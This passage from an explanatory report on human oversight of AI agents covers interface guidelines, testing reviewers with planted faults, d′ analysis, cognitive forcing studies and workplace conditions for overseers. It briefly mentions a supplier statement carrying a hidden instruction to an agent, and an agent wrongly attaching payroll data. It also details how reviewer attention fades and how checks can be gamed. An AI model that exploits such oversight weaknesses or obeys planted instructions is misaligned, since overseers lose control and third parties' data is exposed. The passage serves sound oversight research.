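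The framework is a checklist and does not predict how often people will fail. Cranor acknowledged that its usefulness still needed validation. In the bookkeeper's case, it suggests at least five reasons for one careless click but does not show which mattered most. To find out, a developer could run an experiment in which some people see a preview of the attachment and others see only its name.

### Guidelines for the interface

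Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, reduced 168 candidate recommendations from industry and research to 18 guidelines. They had 49 design practitioners look for examples of the guidelines in 20 products, then reworded some that were unclear. Several would have changed what the bookkeeper saw:

- **Make clear what the system can do.** The permission screen could list the folders that the agent can open, including payroll.
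- **Make clear how well the system can do what it can do.** The agent could warn her that it sometimes fails to match scanned documents.
- **Time services based on context.** It could save questions that are not urgent until she has finished the VAT return.
- **Scope services when in doubt.** If two balances differ and the agent can't explain why, it could ask her before acknowledging a debt.
- **Make clear why the system did what it did.** The prompt could give the agent's reason for attaching the payment file.
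- **Convey the consequences of user actions.** Before she allows all emails, the product could show her which later ones this would cover.
- **Provide global controls.** A single setting could keep the payroll folder out of every task.

Amershi and colleagues developed the guidelines for products such as music recommenders and voice assistants, and some fit agents less well. The guideline "Support efficient correction" is little help once an agent has sent an email, unless the mail program delays delivery. "Learn from user behavior" could make oversight worse if the system treated eighteen quick approvals as a considered preference.

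The practitioners judged whether the guidelines were relevant and clear, but did not assess whether following them prevents mistakes. Microsoft still publishes the guidelines on its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page, with a workbook to help teams choose which to apply. Teams would have to test whether a particular choice works for a particular agent.

### Testing with planted faults

Real faults are usually too rare to test people with, so developers have to plant some. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 past approvals has only an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one.

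A developer could test the bookkeeper's agent by recruiting working bookkeepers to supervise a reconciliation while doing other work. The developer could plant faults such as wages on the second sheet of an attachment, a debt that a scanned credit note had cancelled, and a supplier's statement with a hidden instruction. The test software would hold back every email and payment, so a mistake would harm nobody.

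Each fault needs a harmless counterpart. For the payroll attachment, this could be a payment file that lists only the merchant's own payments. Without such cases, participants could score well by refusing anything unusual. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software on 36 such matched pairs.

Faults should also be rare within each session. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so a test full of them would make the product look safer than it is. But if each person sees only one or two, the developer needs many participants. Suppose 30 bookkeepers each see one payroll attachment and all of them catch it. Even if people miss 10 per cent of such attachments, all 30 bookkeepers would catch theirs about 4 per cent of the time.

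Researchers should record how people check as well as whether they succeed. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (feeling attentive), behavioural oversight (visibly checking) and effective oversight (checking in a way that could reveal the fault). They recorded participants' gaze, heart signals, on-screen actions and finished code. In their earlier interviews, no single behaviour was a reliable sign of good oversight. For example, someone might give an agent a short instruction because they were inattentive or because they knew exactly what to ask for.

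### Telling better judgement from more caution

The most direct measure is the unsafe approval rate, but someone who refuses every request would get a perfect score on it. Hossain and colleagues therefore also measured the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless requests that people approve.

Someone who decided by tossing a coin, without reading the requests, would approve half of the safe ones and half of the unsafe ones. Their unsafe approval rate of 50 per cent would be lower than the 55 per cent for people who saw the ordinary prompt in the approval-interface study.

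Signal detection theory makes it possible to separate judgement from caution. It measures how well people can tell two kinds of case apart, a quantity called discrimination and written d′ ("d-prime"), separately from how readily they raise an alarm. For approval decisions, the formula is:

d′ = z(legitimate approval rate) − z(unsafe approval rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The coin-tosser has the same rate for both kinds of request, so their d′ is 0. The next table shows the calculation for the four interfaces in the study. People used each interface for 120 harmless and 120 unsafe requests.

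| Interface | Harmless requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | z (harmless) | z (unsafe) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 110 | 66 | 1.383 | 0.126 | 1.26 |
| With exact details | 108 | 52 | 1.282 | −0.168 | 1.45 |
| With a full log | 105 | 39 | 1.150 | −0.454 | 1.60 |
| Consequence display | 103 | 29 | 1.073 | −0.701 | 1.77 |

People using the consequence display approved fewer harmless requests as well as fewer unsafe ones, so caution may explain some of the fall in unsafe approvals. To estimate how much, suppose that people with the ordinary prompt approved harmless requests at the same lower rate but were no better at telling the two kinds apart. Their d′ would stay at 1.257, so z for their unsafe approval rate would be 1.073 − 1.257 = −0.184, or a rate of about 43 per cent. On this estimate, caution accounts for about 12 points of the fall from 55 to 24 per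 cent, and better judgement for about 19.

These estimates are imprecise because only 20 people used each interface. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −0.35 to 0.69 between the log and the consequence display, and from about −0.02 to 1.06 between the ordinary prompt and the consequence display. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every decision as independent when each person made twelve. The calculation also pools people who may differ in how cautious they are, which can distort d′. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

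A d′ score from a test may carry over to everyday work better than the unsafe approval rate does. In the research on visual search, making targets rarer changed how much evidence people demanded but did not reliably change how well they could tell targets from other objects. However, d′ does not account for how serious each mistake is. A needless refusal wastes a minute of the bookkeeper's time, while the wrong approval exposes her colleagues' wages, so a developer still needs to look at both approval rates.

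Review time measures the burden of oversight, not its quality. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned display that would have looked like a success to a developer who measured only time and confidence, but it did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

Designers can also measure the burden of oversight as the share of a system's work that people must review to reach a chosen level of reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. Such figures are useful to a buyer only if they allow for the errors that real reviewers miss.

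### Making people commit to a view first

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick judgements by making people think before they can continue. In its best-known form, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which should reduce anchoring. Doctors already used related methods, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

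| Result | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its advice made people less accurate, and forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, so it probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right. It therefore makes most sense where following a wrong suggestion is much worse than rejecting a correct one.

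Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, though, people rated their wish to use the forcing designs often only slightly lower than for the simple explanations (3.62 compared with 3.78 out of 5), and that difference could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. People who liked and trusted their version more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a developer who relies on satisfaction surveys could choose the less safe design.

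The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, 2 per cent of people high in this trait got both the ingredient and its best replacement right without forcing, compared with 11 per cent with it. Among people low in the trait, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient alone.

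Later results are mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that when users' trust was high, a ten-second pause after the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance and improved decisions. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the recommendation did not correct underreliance. A product that copied this approach would need a way to tell how much its user trusts the AI.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgement, one group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed".

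People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty outputs than those who considered a what-if question, but not significantly fewer than the control group. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it performed worse. Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, and in it the odds of an accurate judgement were 55 per cent lower for the assumptions group than for the control group. The same analysis suggests that faulty outputs were easier to judge than correct ones, but the raw results show the opposite. The researchers may have coded the outcome the wrong way round, in which case the assumptions prompt helped. As published, the study is weak evidence on whether the prompt helps or harms.

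Forcing can also fail with difficult professional decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. Showing the merchant's recent documents beside the £1,840 figure would probably help more than making the bookkeeper pause and think.

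Before showing its draft email, the agent could ask her which documents the timber merchant should receive. She would probably name his statement, and the payment file would then stand out. Answering would take a few seconds, whereas making her reconcile all twenty-seven suppliers first would defeat the purpose of the agent. A developer could test the question with planted attachments.

### Six groups of remedies

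Mitchell and colleagues sort ways of supporting overseers into six groups. Most come from older research on automation and decision-making, so the table includes what is known about their use with AI agents.

| Group | Examples | Tests with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Committing to a view first, answering a question before approving | Partial: mixed results with AI-written plans |
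| Decision design | Fewer approvals, review in batches, automated checks before human review | Yes: intermediate checks saved time with a simulated agent, and Anthropic's automated reviewer caught more planted commands than people did |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, tracking of review times and refusals | Partial: planted errors in experiments, but not as routine monitoring at work |
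| Training and exercises | Practice with typical errors, regular work without AI | Little: programmers caught more defects after seeing their earlier results |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Apparently none |
| Role design | Suitable expertise, independence, rewards for careful review | Apparently none |

Mitchell and colleagues propose two of the monitoring methods themselves. One would track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other would track whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

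Planted errors, breaks and rotation have an advantage over most interface changes, because they still work when a tired person doesn't realise how tired they are. Rotation can move people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. The second kind may also slow the loss of skill. Long or high-stakes jobs can be split into shifts.

How much rest people need is uncertain. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but the experiment did not test whether a break would have helped. In the week-long study of security warnings, people's attention recovered only partly overnight, so a short break may not be enough for someone who sees the same prompt every day.

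### What an effective overseer needs

An interface can do well in a test and still fail in a workplace that gives people no time or reason to use it properly. The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer apply to the workplace as well as the interface:

- **Causal power:** they can change the relevant part of the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives them only a "pseudo-option".
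- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including the risk, the actions open to them and what those actions would do.
- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander does not meet this condition.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

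Each condition for effective oversight suggests a test. A developer can press the stop button in the middle of a task, ask people what will happen if they approve a request, and compare their performance early and late in a session. Intentions are harder to test, but an employer can look for reasons staff might prefer not to find a problem. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately don't say how much is enough, so someone still has to set a standard for each use.

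Overseers without real power may also feel less responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than people who had one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight jobs, links the four conditions to features of good work, such as a meaningful role, a chance to master the task, autonomy and enough stimulation.

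Conflicting roles can undermine an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview while correcting unfairness in the system that ranks them. The bookkeeper has a similar conflict, because examining a prompt closely delays her own work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer not benefit from approval, and that employers remove output targets that discourage careful checking. In a firm of eleven people, the owner could review the list of payments before the bank releases them.

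Making people answer for their decisions can encourage them to pay attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who has to file a report after each override may not override an output if they think they could not explain the decision well. An employer that wants explanations could ask for them on a random sample of both approvals and refusals.

### Surveillance and gaming

Designers have to keep measuring after release because products change and users get used to them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. Either could mean that reviewers are paying less attention, but they may also have become more skilled, or the agent more reliable. Planted errors help to tell these explanations apart. If a reviewer misses them, an employer could offer a break, a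 change of task or more training.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this testing is workplace surveillance, and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge staff performance. Developers can avoid the problem for much of the testing by doing it before release with paid volunteers. For testing after release, a large employer can pool results across a department and delete individual records. Pooling within her firm would not protect the bookkeeper, since all the results would be hers. The developer could instead combine results from many customers who had agreed to take part, and show her own score only to her.

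The other objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If there is a minimum review time, people can leave the prompt open and do something else. If their employer rewards them for catching planted errors, they may refuse anything odd or learn what the planted errors look like. Developers can also cheat by planting errors that are easy to spot. Reporting d′ with both approval rates shows when reviewers are simply refusing more. Someone outside the product team can write new errors for each round.

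These precautions work less well when people's pay depends on the result. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to reward high-quality oversight, but rewarding individuals would require scoring them, which brings back both objections. It is safer for an employer to start by removing any target for the number of tasks completed, because that needs no monitoring.
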